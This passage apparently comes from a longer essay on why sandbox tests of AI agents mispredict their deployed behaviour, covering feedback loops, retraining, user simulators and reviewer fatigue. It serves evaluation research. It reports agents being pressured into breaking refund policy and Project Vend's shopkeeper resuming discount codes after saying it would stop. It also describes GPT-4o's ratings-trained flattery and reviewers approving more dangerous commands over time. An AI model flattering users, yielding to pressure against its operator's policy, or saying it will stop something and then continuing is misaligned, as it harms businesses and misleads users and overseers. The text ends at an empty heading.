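New ways of pressing the agent are worse because they can push the breach rate above the supposed maximum. Suppose 60% of customers accept the agent's answer, 30% press in ways the sandbox covered, and 10% use a trick from a forum that works six times in ten. The breach rate is then 0.6% + 2.4% + 6% = 9%. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from software. A two-week trial of a coding agent might cover routine debugging, and users might then start giving it code migrations. Reweighting can correct for a change in how common the tested tasks are, but no amount of data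 on debugging will show how the agent handles a task the trial never included.

An agent's behaviour in nearby cases may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines this problem for agents that choose whatever their internal model of the world predicts will score best. Its example is a medical system that has learned the exact effects of two treatments in its training environment and must now choose between them for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds fixed. Two internal models fit everything observed in training equally well but lead to opposite choices. Under fixed blood pressure, the treatments' expected scores are 0.2 and 0.8 in one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 in the other. The paper also derives conditions under which an observer can rule some choices out. These are easier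 to meet when the new situation was common in training, which a trick that nobody had thought of before release almost certainly was not.

### Unrolling a loop

A selection diagram cannot contain a cycle. But a feedback loop is a cycle, in which pressing leads to forbidden refunds and these lead to more pressing. The standard remedy is to unroll it by giving each period its own copy of the variables:

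Z₁ → Y₁ → Z₂ → Y₂ → …

The agent, X, has arrows to all of them. No variable now causes itself, so the evaluator can work forward one period at a time. A sandbox that resets between runs lacks the arrow from Y₁ to Z₂.

Selection diagrams normally assume that both settings have the same arrows and differ only in how the mechanisms work. Bareinboim and Pearl relax that assumption by drawing the target's diagram and adding the marks to it. The evaluator should likewise start from the deployment diagram, because an evaluator who starts from the sandbox's diagram is likely to leave out the arrows that exist only in deployment.

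Here is one step of the calculation. In their first conversations 5% of customers press, and the breach rate is 1.35%. Suppose that customers who got a forbidden refund press 90% of the time when they next ask for one, while everyone else still presses 5% of the time. The share who press on the second occasion is

0.0135 × 90% + 0.9865 × 5% ≈ 6.1%,

and the breach rate rises to about 1.43%. If customers remember only their latest conversation, further rounds add almost nothing. So people who learn only from their own refunds can't plausibly take the share to 40%. For that, they would have to learn from one another.

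Unrolling also has drawbacks. The evaluator must choose a length for each period and usually has to assume that the mechanisms stay the same from one period to the next. The data must also cover the situations that arise during those periods. For example, records from before anyone knew the trick don't show how the public behaves once everyone knows it.

### When one conversation changes another

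Interference occurs when treating one unit changes the outcome of another, so runs are not independent. For example, if a customer posts an argument that worked on the agent to a forum, that conversation changes the agent's conversations with other customers.

Interference makes P(y | do(x)) ambiguous, because the result for one customer depends on which agent the other customers have. The quantity to estimate is therefore P(yᵢ | do(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)), the outcome for customer *i* given the agents assigned to everyone. At the German petrol stations, margins rose only when both stations adopted the software, so a trial at one station and a trial at both would measure different effects. Likewise, a shop that tests its agent on a random 1% of real customers may get a correct result that doesn't hold at full release, when many more people discover tricks and share them.

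The usual remedy is to make the units larger, so that people who influence one another fall inside the same one. A unit might be a region or a whole market, and Z would then be the share of its customers who press. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the pattern of interference, and notes that existing reporting standards neglect the problem. Making the units larger leaves fewer of them, and a shop whose customers all read the same forum has only one unit. Experiments that measure interference come later, with staged release.

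Treating related runs as independent also makes results look more certain than they are, even when no run affects another. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. Analyzing all the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems about 19% of the time. Using the repository as the unit of analysis reduced this to 3.5%. The shop's margin of error after 10,000 live conversations could likewise be too small if it treats them as independent, since thousands of them may involve the same trick.

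### Working without the true diagram

All of this relies on a diagram that nobody at the shop can be sure is right. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that the analyst must know enough to judge, at least roughly, where the two settings may differ. They reply that drawing causal conclusions from observational data always takes similar knowledge, and that the formal analysis at least shows which knowledge is missing and how much the conclusion depends on it. Bareinboim and Pearl add that algorithms for discovering causal structure might help to infer a diagram from data. Such algorithms can't fully solve the problem, because in the language skills example two diagrams fit the same data but required different formulas.

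Several candidate diagrams may lead to the same decision. The breach rate will be 2.4% if customers press this agent no more than they pressed the clerks, and 3.8% if they learn to press it. A shop that can tolerate 5% doesn't need to settle which diagram is right. For a shop with a limit of 3%, the release depends on the arrow from the agent to its customers, so the shop should focus on that arrow. It is also safer to mark too much than too little, because an unnecessary mark requires more data or widens the range, while a missing one can produce a precise answer that is wrong.

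*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with an interval. The method is meant to give an answer where the classical theory gives none, either because no formula exists or because there are no target data to put into the formula. Developers are normally in the second situation before release. The intervals contained the true value in tests on synthetic data and on one ecological dataset. But someone still has to state in advance how far the mechanisms might shift, and the method assumes diagrams without cycles, so any loop has to be unrolled first.

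The shop can deploy the same agent it tested, so it has good reason to leave the agent's behaviour unmarked. The main exception is evaluation awareness, which would also require a mark at Y.

### Uses of the method in 2025 and 2026

Most recent applications to AI and software deal with a changed mix of cases. In *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026) report that, to their knowledge, nobody in their field had adopted these methods. Experiments in that field often use students in place of professional developers, and students may gain more from an AI assistant because they have less experience. Frattini and colleagues simulated a population of 1,000 in which the assistant's true average effect was 16.7 points and inexperienced people were more likely to join the experiment. Simply comparing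 the groups greatly overestimated the effect. Two transport methods, which used the population's actual distribution of experience, gave estimates close to the true effect, though one was much less precise. The team advises researchers who already have a sample of students to recruit a few senior engineers before adding more students, because reweighting cannot represent a group missing from the sample.

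*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2025) applies selection diagrams to agents that learn by trying actions and observing rewards. Its algorithm uses data from other environments to narrow down which actions are worth trying in the new one. Park and Lee warn that the best action in one environment can be the wrong choice in another. Their example is a treatment chosen in Houston for patients in Boston, where an unmeasured trait is more common. If a drug helps people without the trait and harms those with it, giving it to everyone can do more good than harm when 40% have the trait, but more harm than good when 70% do. The paper does not model an environment that adapts to the agent.

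Developers often use a second language model to judge whether an agent succeeded, measure the judge's error rates once, and use them to correct every agent's score. Ameur and colleagues examine whether those error rates carry over. In an earlier analysis that they cite, three judges recognised 84% to 88% of true successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. In their own simulation of four agents, the usual correction was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Having people check a random sample of runs kept the error below 0.3 points. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) adds that a judge's calibration can fail even when the prompts are identical, because a new model writes different kinds of answers. Coupling could cause the same problem at the refund shop, where customers who press the agent make conversations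 longer, so the judge may become less reliable just as breaches become more common.

General guidance on AI testing tends to assume that the inputs in deployment do not depend on which agent is released. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) requires, among other things, that test inputs represent the distribution of inputs in deployment. This is reasonable when that assumption holds. With coupling, however, each agent produces its own distribution of inputs, which does not exist before release, so test inputs cannot yet represent it.

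*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest application to agent sandboxes. It argues that evidence from components tested alone needs a "transfer link" before it can support a claim about the whole system. In its experiment, two agents worked in relay on command-line tasks. The first took up to seven steps, and the second then continued from the files the first had left, for up to eight more. The second agent broke the sandbox's policy in 17.8% of runs when tested from a clean start, in 11.5% in the actual relay, and in 11.8% to 11.9% when started from saved copies of the first agent's workspace.

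In the terms used above, the workspace is the intermediate variable Z, and the clean start gave it the wrong distribution. With the right distribution, the test results matched the relay, as the formula predicts. The clean start was too pessimistic, so leaving out coupling does not always make an agent look better. Both agents broke the policy in four times as many relays as they would have if their errors were independent, so multiplying their separate rates would have understated the risk of a double failure by a factor of four.

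This evidence is encouraging but covers a narrow case. The relay joined two copies of one agent, and even the "live" runs took place inside a sandbox. Zhao and colleagues could save the workspace and hand it to the second agent as often as they liked. The refund shop can't save a copy of how its customers will behave after six months with the new agent, so it has to estimate their response some other way.

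## Estimating the strength of a missing feedback loop

The refund shop's forecast of a 3.8% breach rate depended on a guess that 40% of customers would eventually pressure the agent. The shop can replace that with a narrower guess about how customers react to each forbidden refund, which is easier to check. It first has to know which feedback loops its sandbox removes.

### Listing the loops

The simplest method is to follow each of the agent's outputs to whoever or whatever receives it, and ask what returns to the agent and when. If nothing returns, there is no loop, however much harm the output does. For the refund agent the list might begin like this:

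| Output | Receiver | What returns | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund decision | The customer | More or less pressing next time | At the next request |
| Refund decision, posted on a forum | Other customers | Copied arguments | Within days or weeks |
| Note in a customer's file | The agent, in a later conversation | A precedent | At the next request |
| Monthly refund totals | Staff who check decisions | Tighter or looser instructions | A month later |
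| Transcripts | The developer's training data | A changed model | After retraining |

A sandbox that resets after every conversation cuts all five.

A list built from outputs can still leave out a receiver. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) offers a way to check for omissions by starting from what a decision changes. It reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and sorts the loops by whether the decision changes who turns up, what those people are like, what the system records about them, how their cases turn out, or the data for retraining. Changes in who turns up are easy to miss. For example, speech assistants understand non-native speakers less well, so some of them stop using the assistants, and later data come increasingly from native speakers. The refund agent might likewise drive away customers who dislike arguing, which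 would raise the share who press even if nobody had learned anything.

### From one pass to the settled effect

Suppose a tester has measured an agent's direct effect, *d*, with the loop cut. In deployment, a share *g* of that effect returns as a further effect after one pass round the loop. The same share of the further effect then returns, and so on:

total effect = d + gd + g²d + g³d + … = d / (1 − g).

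If the loop gain *g* lies between −1 and 1, the direct effect and all later passes around the loop add up to 1/(1 − *g*) times the direct effect. This multiplier is 1.25 for a gain of 0.2, 2 for a gain of 0.5 and 10 for a gain of 0.9. Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, derives the same formula for the climate, where warming adds water vapour to the air and the vapour causes more warming. Roe calls *g* the feedback factor and uses "gain" for the whole multiplier. He also points out that, contrary to a common belief, an amplifying loop runs away only when *g* is 1 or more. Each pass then returns at least as much as the one before, and growth continues until something outside the formula stops it.

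For the refund agent, let *v* be the breach rate in per cent and *p* the share of customers who press. Then

v = 1 + 7p

p = 0.05 + 0.0921v.

The first equation combines the sandbox's two breach rates, 1% and 8%. The second describes the customers. Five per cent would press an agent that never gave in, and each forbidden refund leads to about nine more conversations in which somebody presses. The 0.0921 is an invented figure, chosen to match the 40% used earlier. Putting the second equation into the first gives

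v = 1.35 + 0.645v, so v = 1.35 / (1 − 0.645) ≈ 3.8.

The gain of 0.645 is the product of 7 and 0.0921. The shop can measure the 7 precisely in a sandbox, but the 0.0921 depends on how customers behave. If people learned only from their own refunds, as in the earlier calculation, the gain would be about 0.06, so nearly all of the amplification comes from customers talking to one another.

The formula also changes which improvements look worthwhile. Suppose the developer could cut breaches under pressure from 8% to 6%, as before, but without causing more argument. The sandbox rate would again fall by only 0.1 percentage points, but the gain would fall to 0.46 and the deployed rate would settle at 2.3% instead of 3.8%.

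An error in *g* matters more as *g* gets closer to 1. Roe shows that the error in the result is roughly the error in *g* times the square of the multiplier. He illustrates this with climate models whose combined gain is about 0.65, give or take 0.13. With the same uncertainty, the refund agent's breach rate could be anywhere from 2.8% to 6.0%, a range that extends much further above 3.8% than below it. A shop with a limit of 3% may do better to work backwards from that limit. It stays within the limit if *g* is below 0.55, which means fewer than about eight pressing conversations for each forbidden refund. Someone who knows the customers may be able to judge whether that is plausible.

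### Why short tests miss slow loops

Suppose each pass takes a month, because customers need that long to hear about refunds and make requests of their own. The breach rate is 1.35% in the first month, 2.22% in the second and 2.78% in the third. A three-month test ends at about 2.8%, one percentage point below the settled rate of 3.8%, and a tester who reports the three-month average will give 2.1%. The rate first comes within a tenth of a point of 3.8% in the ninth month.

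Short tests underestimate strong loops the most. In its third cycle, a test shows 97% of the settled rate if the gain g is 0.3, 73% if it is 0.645 and only 27% if it is 0.9. Roe finds the same pattern in the climate, where the time needed to settle grows in proportion to 1/(1 − g). A flat result after a few weeks is therefore weak evidence that a loop is harmless. Margins at the German petrol stations, for example, didn't clearly change for six months.

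### When the model learns from data it has changed

The last loop in the table runs through the developer, who may retrain the model on conversations that its current version helped shape. OpenAI encountered such a loop when it retrained a chatbot on user ratings. The theory of performative prediction covers models that change their own future training data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) presents the standard form of the theory.

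Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the data that people produce once the developer deploys model θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. Perdomo and colleagues instead limit how fast it can change. The map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖.

The right-hand side contains the distance between the two models' parameters. W₁ is the earth mover's distance. If each set of data were a pile of earth, W₁ would be the least work needed to turn one pile into the other.

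In repeated retraining, the developer fits a model to the current data, deploys it, collects the new data and fits again. How far each new model moves depends on the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises. Its strong convexity, γ, describes how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A steep bowl holds the model in place. Its smoothness constant, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining brings any two starting models to within εβ/γ times their previous distance. Retraining therefore settles on a single model if

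ε < γ/β.

The factor εβ/γ corresponds to the loop gain. The data respond to a change in the model by at most ε, and the model responds to a change in the data by at most β/γ, so the product is the most that one pass around the loop can return. Unlike *g*, it has no sign and is only an upper limit, so retraining may still settle when it is above 1. In one of the paper's examples, εβ/γ equals *g*. The true strength of a pattern is μ, and deploying a model that predicts strength θ adds εθ to it. Each retraining then produces a new prediction of μ + εθ, and the predictions settle at μ/(1 − ε).

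A model that has stopped changing may still be a bad one. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare such stable points to echo chambers, because data collected under the model give no reason to change it even if a better one exists. A refund agent that breaks policy in 3.8% of conversations every month is stable in the same way.

The condition can be stricter if the population responds to its own previous state as well as to the current model, as in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022). In the paper's example, β equals γ, so the original condition would allow any sensitivity ε below 1. But the two responses add up to a gain of 2ε, so retraining settles only if ε is below 1/2.

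It is doubtful that real systems often meet these conditions. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice". For example, when doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold, a tiny change in the model can move a patient across it and cause a jump in outcomes. Their method avoids the assumption by choosing at random among several models. However, it requires a convex loss, and the number of deployments grows with the number of parameters, so it offers little direct help with retraining a large language model.

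Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyzes language models directly, using theorems rather than experiments. In each round, a share λ of the training data comes from the latest model, and the rest is fresh data from a source that the model doesn't influence. The model's error, meaning its distance from that source, is multiplied by λ each round, so λ is the loop gain. If the model generates 90% of the data, about 35% of the original error remains after ten rounds and 10% after 22. The error shrinks much more slowly if the developer also keeps all the generated text from earlier rounds. With no fresh data, the model doesn't change, so its original error remains.

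Hardt's result assumes unlimited data, and the last case is worse with finite samples. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates why with a die. Someone who rolls it ten times has about a 16% chance of never seeing a two, and if they then reweight the die to match those rolls, it can never land on two. Language models lose rare patterns in a similar way, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the decline starts sooner when a high share of each round's data is generated. *RAG Collapse* finds that responses also collapse without retraining when a model retrieves documents it wrote itself, so the refund agent's notes in customer files could be a risk.

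Hardt also estimates the gain from the first few rounds by dividing each change by the one before it. For the refund agent, the monthly rises are 0.87 and 0.56 points, so the estimated gain is 0.56/0.87, or about 0.645. The shop could then calculate the settled rate without waiting for it. But with 10,000 conversations a month, the margin of error on the second rise alone is more than 0.4 points. The method also fails if customers' behaviour is drifting for other reasons, such as a recession.

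Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, estimate the sensitivity by making small deliberate changes to the deployed model and observing how the data change. One test used a router, which chooses the language model that answers each question and then learns from the resulting answers. Ordinary confidence regions covered the next version of the model about as often as they should, but could miss the stable point far more often than their stated error rate. Similarly, a shop that measures this month's breach rate precisely can be too confident about next year's.

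### Which loops to examine first

Gain is the natural place to start, but the shop shouldn't rank each loop as if it were alone. The gains of loops that act together add up, so the loops can amplify an effect by more than their separate multipliers suggest. In Roe's example, a loop that would amplify an effect 1.5 times alone and another that would double it amplify it six times together. If the refund agent's habit of treating its own notes as precedents has a gain of 0.15, it would by itself raise the breach rate from 1.35% to 1.6%, which a tester might well ignore. Alongside the customers' loop, it would raise the rate from 3.8% to 6.6%.

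The tester next compares the loop's delay with the length of the test. A loop that takes an hour will show up in a week-long test if the tester builds it in, but one that takes three months needs a longer test or an estimate from another source. Slow loops do at least give staff time to notice the trend and intervene.

Some loops start only after a rare event, so the number of exposures matters too. If one customer in 10,000 would find a trick that works, a test of 1,000 realistic conversations will miss it about nine times in ten. A shop with 50,000 conversations a month will almost certainly encounter it in the first month.

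The gain from copied tricks depends on how similar the copies of the agent are. If the shop ran ten different agents and the trick worked on only one of them, a customer who copied it from a forum would meet the vulnerable agent one time in ten. The gain would then be about a tenth of what it is with identical copies, unless customers could try again.

Finally, the shop should consider which effects it could undo. It can restore altered customer files from a backup and go back to an earlier model, but it can't make customers forget that pressing the agent works. I would put the forum loop first for this shop because it is fast and hard to reverse, and every copy of the agent shares the weakness. The notes loop can be left to monitoring after release, as long as someone keeps the backups.

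### Where the linear rule misleads

The formula assumes that the gain stays the same as the effect grows. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, criticise earlier work by Roe and a colleague on this point, showing that the range over which 1/(1 − *g*) is accurate shrinks to nothing as *g* approaches 1, and that realistic curvature keeps the response finite. If customers' reactions pushed the refund agent's gain to 0.9, the formula would predict a breach rate of 13.5%, but the rate can't exceed 8% even if every customer presses. The shop should treat a calculated gain near 1 as a warning of a large change and not rely on the exact figure.

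Thresholds cause the opposite error, because the gain can look like zero until the system crosses one. For example, 5% of customers might press the agent while the breach rate stays below 2%, but 60% might do so once the rate passes 2% and news outlets report the breaches. A careful pilot would show a steady breach rate of 1.35% and no sign of a loop. But if one bad week pushed the rate past 2%, it would jump to 5.2% and stay there. The same agent has two stable breach rates, just as Zaliapin and Ghil's simple climate model has two stable climates under the same sunlight, today's and a frozen one.

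Damping loops, which have negative gains, can make deployment safer than the test. If staff tighten the agent's instructions when they spot forbidden refunds, and this loop has a gain of −0.4, the breach rate settles at 0.96% when customers don't react and at 1.8% when they do. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender that initially underestimated one group's interest in a video. The error disappeared as the recommender recorded what people clicked, so a test on the first day's data would have shown a bias that normal use removes.

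A damping loop can also overshoot if the correction is strong and arrives late. With a gain of −1.5, the formula gives 0.54%, but the rate may never settle there if staff adjust the instructions only once a month. After a month at 1.35%, they tighten the instructions so much that breaches stop. After a clean month, they relax them, and the rate returns to 1.35%. A tester who sampled only the clean months would conclude that the agent never breaks policy. In an example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper, retraining likewise alternates between 1 and 0 for ever.

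## Testing how users, customers and overseers respond

The refund shop still needs to find out how many customers will pressure its agent. Testers usually estimate this with a user simulator, which costs little to run and can repeat the same conversation thousands of times. The results apply to real customers only if the simulator behaves like them in the ways that affect the test's outcome.

### How simulated customers differ from people

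Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), a test for customer service agents. In each task, the user has a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and the agent has a database and a set of policies to follow. A language model normally simulates the user. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced that model with 451 people, who worked through 165 airline and retail tasks with the same agent. They then compared the people's behaviour with that of 31 simulators on four dimensions. The examples below come from two of these simulators: GPT-4o, a general model, and UserLM-8B, a small model trained to imitate users.

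| Dimension | Example | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Sharing information | Order numbers, emails and similar details per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Turns that try another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

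To score each measure, they compared the simulator's average, M, with the average for people, H:

score = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. An overall index averages the scores on the four dimensions with two others, for how well the simulator reproduces the agent's success rates and how closely its ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

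The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and had a higher success rate, up to 77.8%, with most of the general-purpose simulators. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated users volunteering everything the agent needs and staying cooperative when it makes mistakes. In the air purifier task, GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three turns, while a person typed fragments, couldn't identify the order and took eight. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in three of four kinds of planning task, where people worked step by step and simulators more often asked for a whole plan at once.

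This explanation is plausible, but making a simulator less cooperative doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, it became less polite, as they intended. But its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its average error in predicting the agent's success rate rose from 18 to 29 percentage points. Models built to imitate users made the agent fail more often than people did, probably because the models followed the task instructions badly.

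The index also mixes behaviour that matters to a test with behaviour that doesn't. GPT-4o did poorly on style, which includes how often users type dashes, but its predictions of the agent's success were off by only 9.6 points on average, not much worse than the 8.1-point difference between groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best index score, but its predictions were off by 11.9 points. For the refund shop, how often users press should matter far more than how often they use dashes.

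### Where two studies of the same test disagree

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers first changed only the model that played the user, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team could therefore report a gain of nearly nine percentage points without changing its agent.

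For the comparison with people, they ran each task five times with simulated users and chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. On these 18 tasks, the agent succeeded half the time with simulated users and 45.2% of the time with American participants. On the hardest tasks, which it had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On moderately hard tasks, its success rate fell from 60% with simulated users to 39.0% with people.

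Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators make the agent's work easier, whereas these results suggest that they make the hardest tasks harder. Part of the disagreement comes from the way Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks. If the simulated success rate is zero, the agent's success rate with people can only be the same or higher, so any difference makes the simulator look too pessimistic. The small number of runs also matters, because an agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task will fail all five runs about one time in six. These effects don't explain the fall from 60% to 39.0%, though that result is based on only three tasks. On average, both studies found simulators too optimistic, by about five points in one and by up to 14 in the other.

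When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, its predictions improved for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but got worse for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so no single simulated success rate could have been right for both groups.

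A simulator may also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users, but for only about 25% of those with people. Users caused most of the remaining failures, for instance by misunderstanding the task. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might neglect how it handles a confused customer.

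Both studies mainly measure input mismatch. Zhou and colleagues collected 495 conversations from 451 people, so nearly everyone took part once, and Seshadri and colleagues gave each person four different tasks. The participants were also playing a role, with no money of their own at stake. To observe coupling, testers need participants who come back and care about the outcome.

### When the agent remembers the user

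Chat services increasingly store what users tell them, so earlier conversations can affect later answers even if the user has learned nothing. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. They compared the results with the same models' answers when called directly, with no history. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without a history and 35% of the time in users' accounts. Across the accounts, the models gave all four possible answers to one multiple-choice question on medicine.

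Personal history may not explain the whole difference, because a chat service can add its own instructions and tools to the model. The researchers also chose benchmark questions whose answers already varied. But they also found an effect without the chat services, when they gave the models the histories or profiles of ten simulated users. Scores on a 514-question knowledge test then varied by about 3.7 points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for every simulated user than in any run without one.

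Simulated profiles produced at least as much variety in recommendations as the real accounts did, so they are a promising substitute, but equally varied recommendations can still be wrong. The study compared users at one moment and did not follow them as their histories built up, so it shows that the agent's starting state matters but not how much the agent's own answers created that state. The refund shop should at least test its agent on customer files that already contain months of the agent's notes, as well as on blank ones.

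### Customers who came back to the same shop

In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The experiment, Project Vend, was a partnership with Andon Labs, which had already built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business for testing whether models can work for days or weeks without help. The shop was meant to show how such simulated research carries over to the physical world. Real customers could message the agent at any time, and they caused many of its problems.

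An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, which started a craze for metal objects. The agent quoted prices without checking its costs, and its net worth fell most steeply when it bought many cubes and priced them below cost. Employees also talked it into issuing discount codes, and many others then cited those discounts to get their own prices lowered. This is the forum loop from the refund example, within one office. When an employee pointed out that almost all the customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent said it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

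Anthropic's report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), describes four repairs: Anthropic installed newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, made it research prices before quoting them and appointed a second agent as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, and these gave up the whole price of an item instead of part of it. A tester who counted only discounts would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

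The customers changed too, growing tired of asking for discounts largely because they had "moved on to other tricks". One proposed a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, which both agents welcomed until someone told them that American law forbids such contracts. Another persuaded the shopkeeper that an employee had been elected the company's chief executive. The shop still performed much better overall, and weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared, but Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so no one can tell from the record how much each repair contributed.

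After some months the staff made fewer attempts to break the shop, and Anthropic gave an installation to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found further ways to get free goods. A month with few failures late in a trial can mean that the agent has improved or that its testers have lost interest, and bringing in new testers is a good way to find out which. An AI company's employees probably probe an agent harder than a shop's customers would, so Project Vend is better evidence of what customers may learn to do than of how many will do it.

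### What overseers do after months without trouble

People who check an agent's work also learn from its past performance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in Claude Code, a programming agent. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for fairly new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

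The figures fit that reading, but they don't show that oversight stays as effective. A turn without approvals can run longer, which leaves more time to interrupt it. People who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. The most common reason people interrupted was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

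*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a more direct test. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The 1,053 paid testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they seem to review some things more carefully than others. Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic replacement for manual approval, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. Still, the decline within a session suggests that short tests may overestimate how often reviewers block dangerous commands, because reviewers mostly see harmless requests before a dangerous one arrives.

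Such a decline matters more when the reviewers were good to begin with. When the share they block falls from 17% to 5%, the share that gets through rises from 83% to 95%, an increase of about one-seventh. But suppose the refund shop's staff catch 90% of forbidden refunds in the first week and 50% after six months. Five times as many would then get through, even though the agent had not changed.

Experience can also change the work that people give an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while running software, analysing data and writing documents took up more of the total. New users and better models surely contributed, so the change doesn't reflect learning alone, but a test that matched the work in October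 would have given bug fixing far too much weight by April.

Results also depend on how well users can rescue a failing session. When a session ran into trouble, users whom Claude rated as experts at the task still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. A trial in which the agent's own developers act as users may therefore make the agent look more reliable than it will be for beginners.

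### When developers train on approval

Customers can also change the agent itself through their ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

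The update's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. It completed the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

None of the offline tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI judged the live trial partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it. The company therefore had less independent evidence than two favourable tests would normally provide. It also said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, which is a reason to test the combined update as thoroughly as its parts.

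In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. That may explain how the model came to flatter users, and it is a real case of the retraining loop that the previous section described in theory. It doesn't explain why the tests missed the problem, because the flattery was obvious within three days of release. A direct test for flattery before release would probably have caught it without simulating months of use. OpenAI has since added such tests and said that problems of this kind can now block a release even when the live trial looks good.

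The refund shop could easily make the same mistake. A customer who gets a forbidden refund will probably rate the conversation highly, so training on ratings would reward the agent for breaking policy, and the agent would appear to improve in a trial that measured satisfaction. Even on τ-bench, participants with nothing to gain judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check as successful. The shop therefore needs a separate check of whether the agent followed its policy.

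### A procedure for the refund shop

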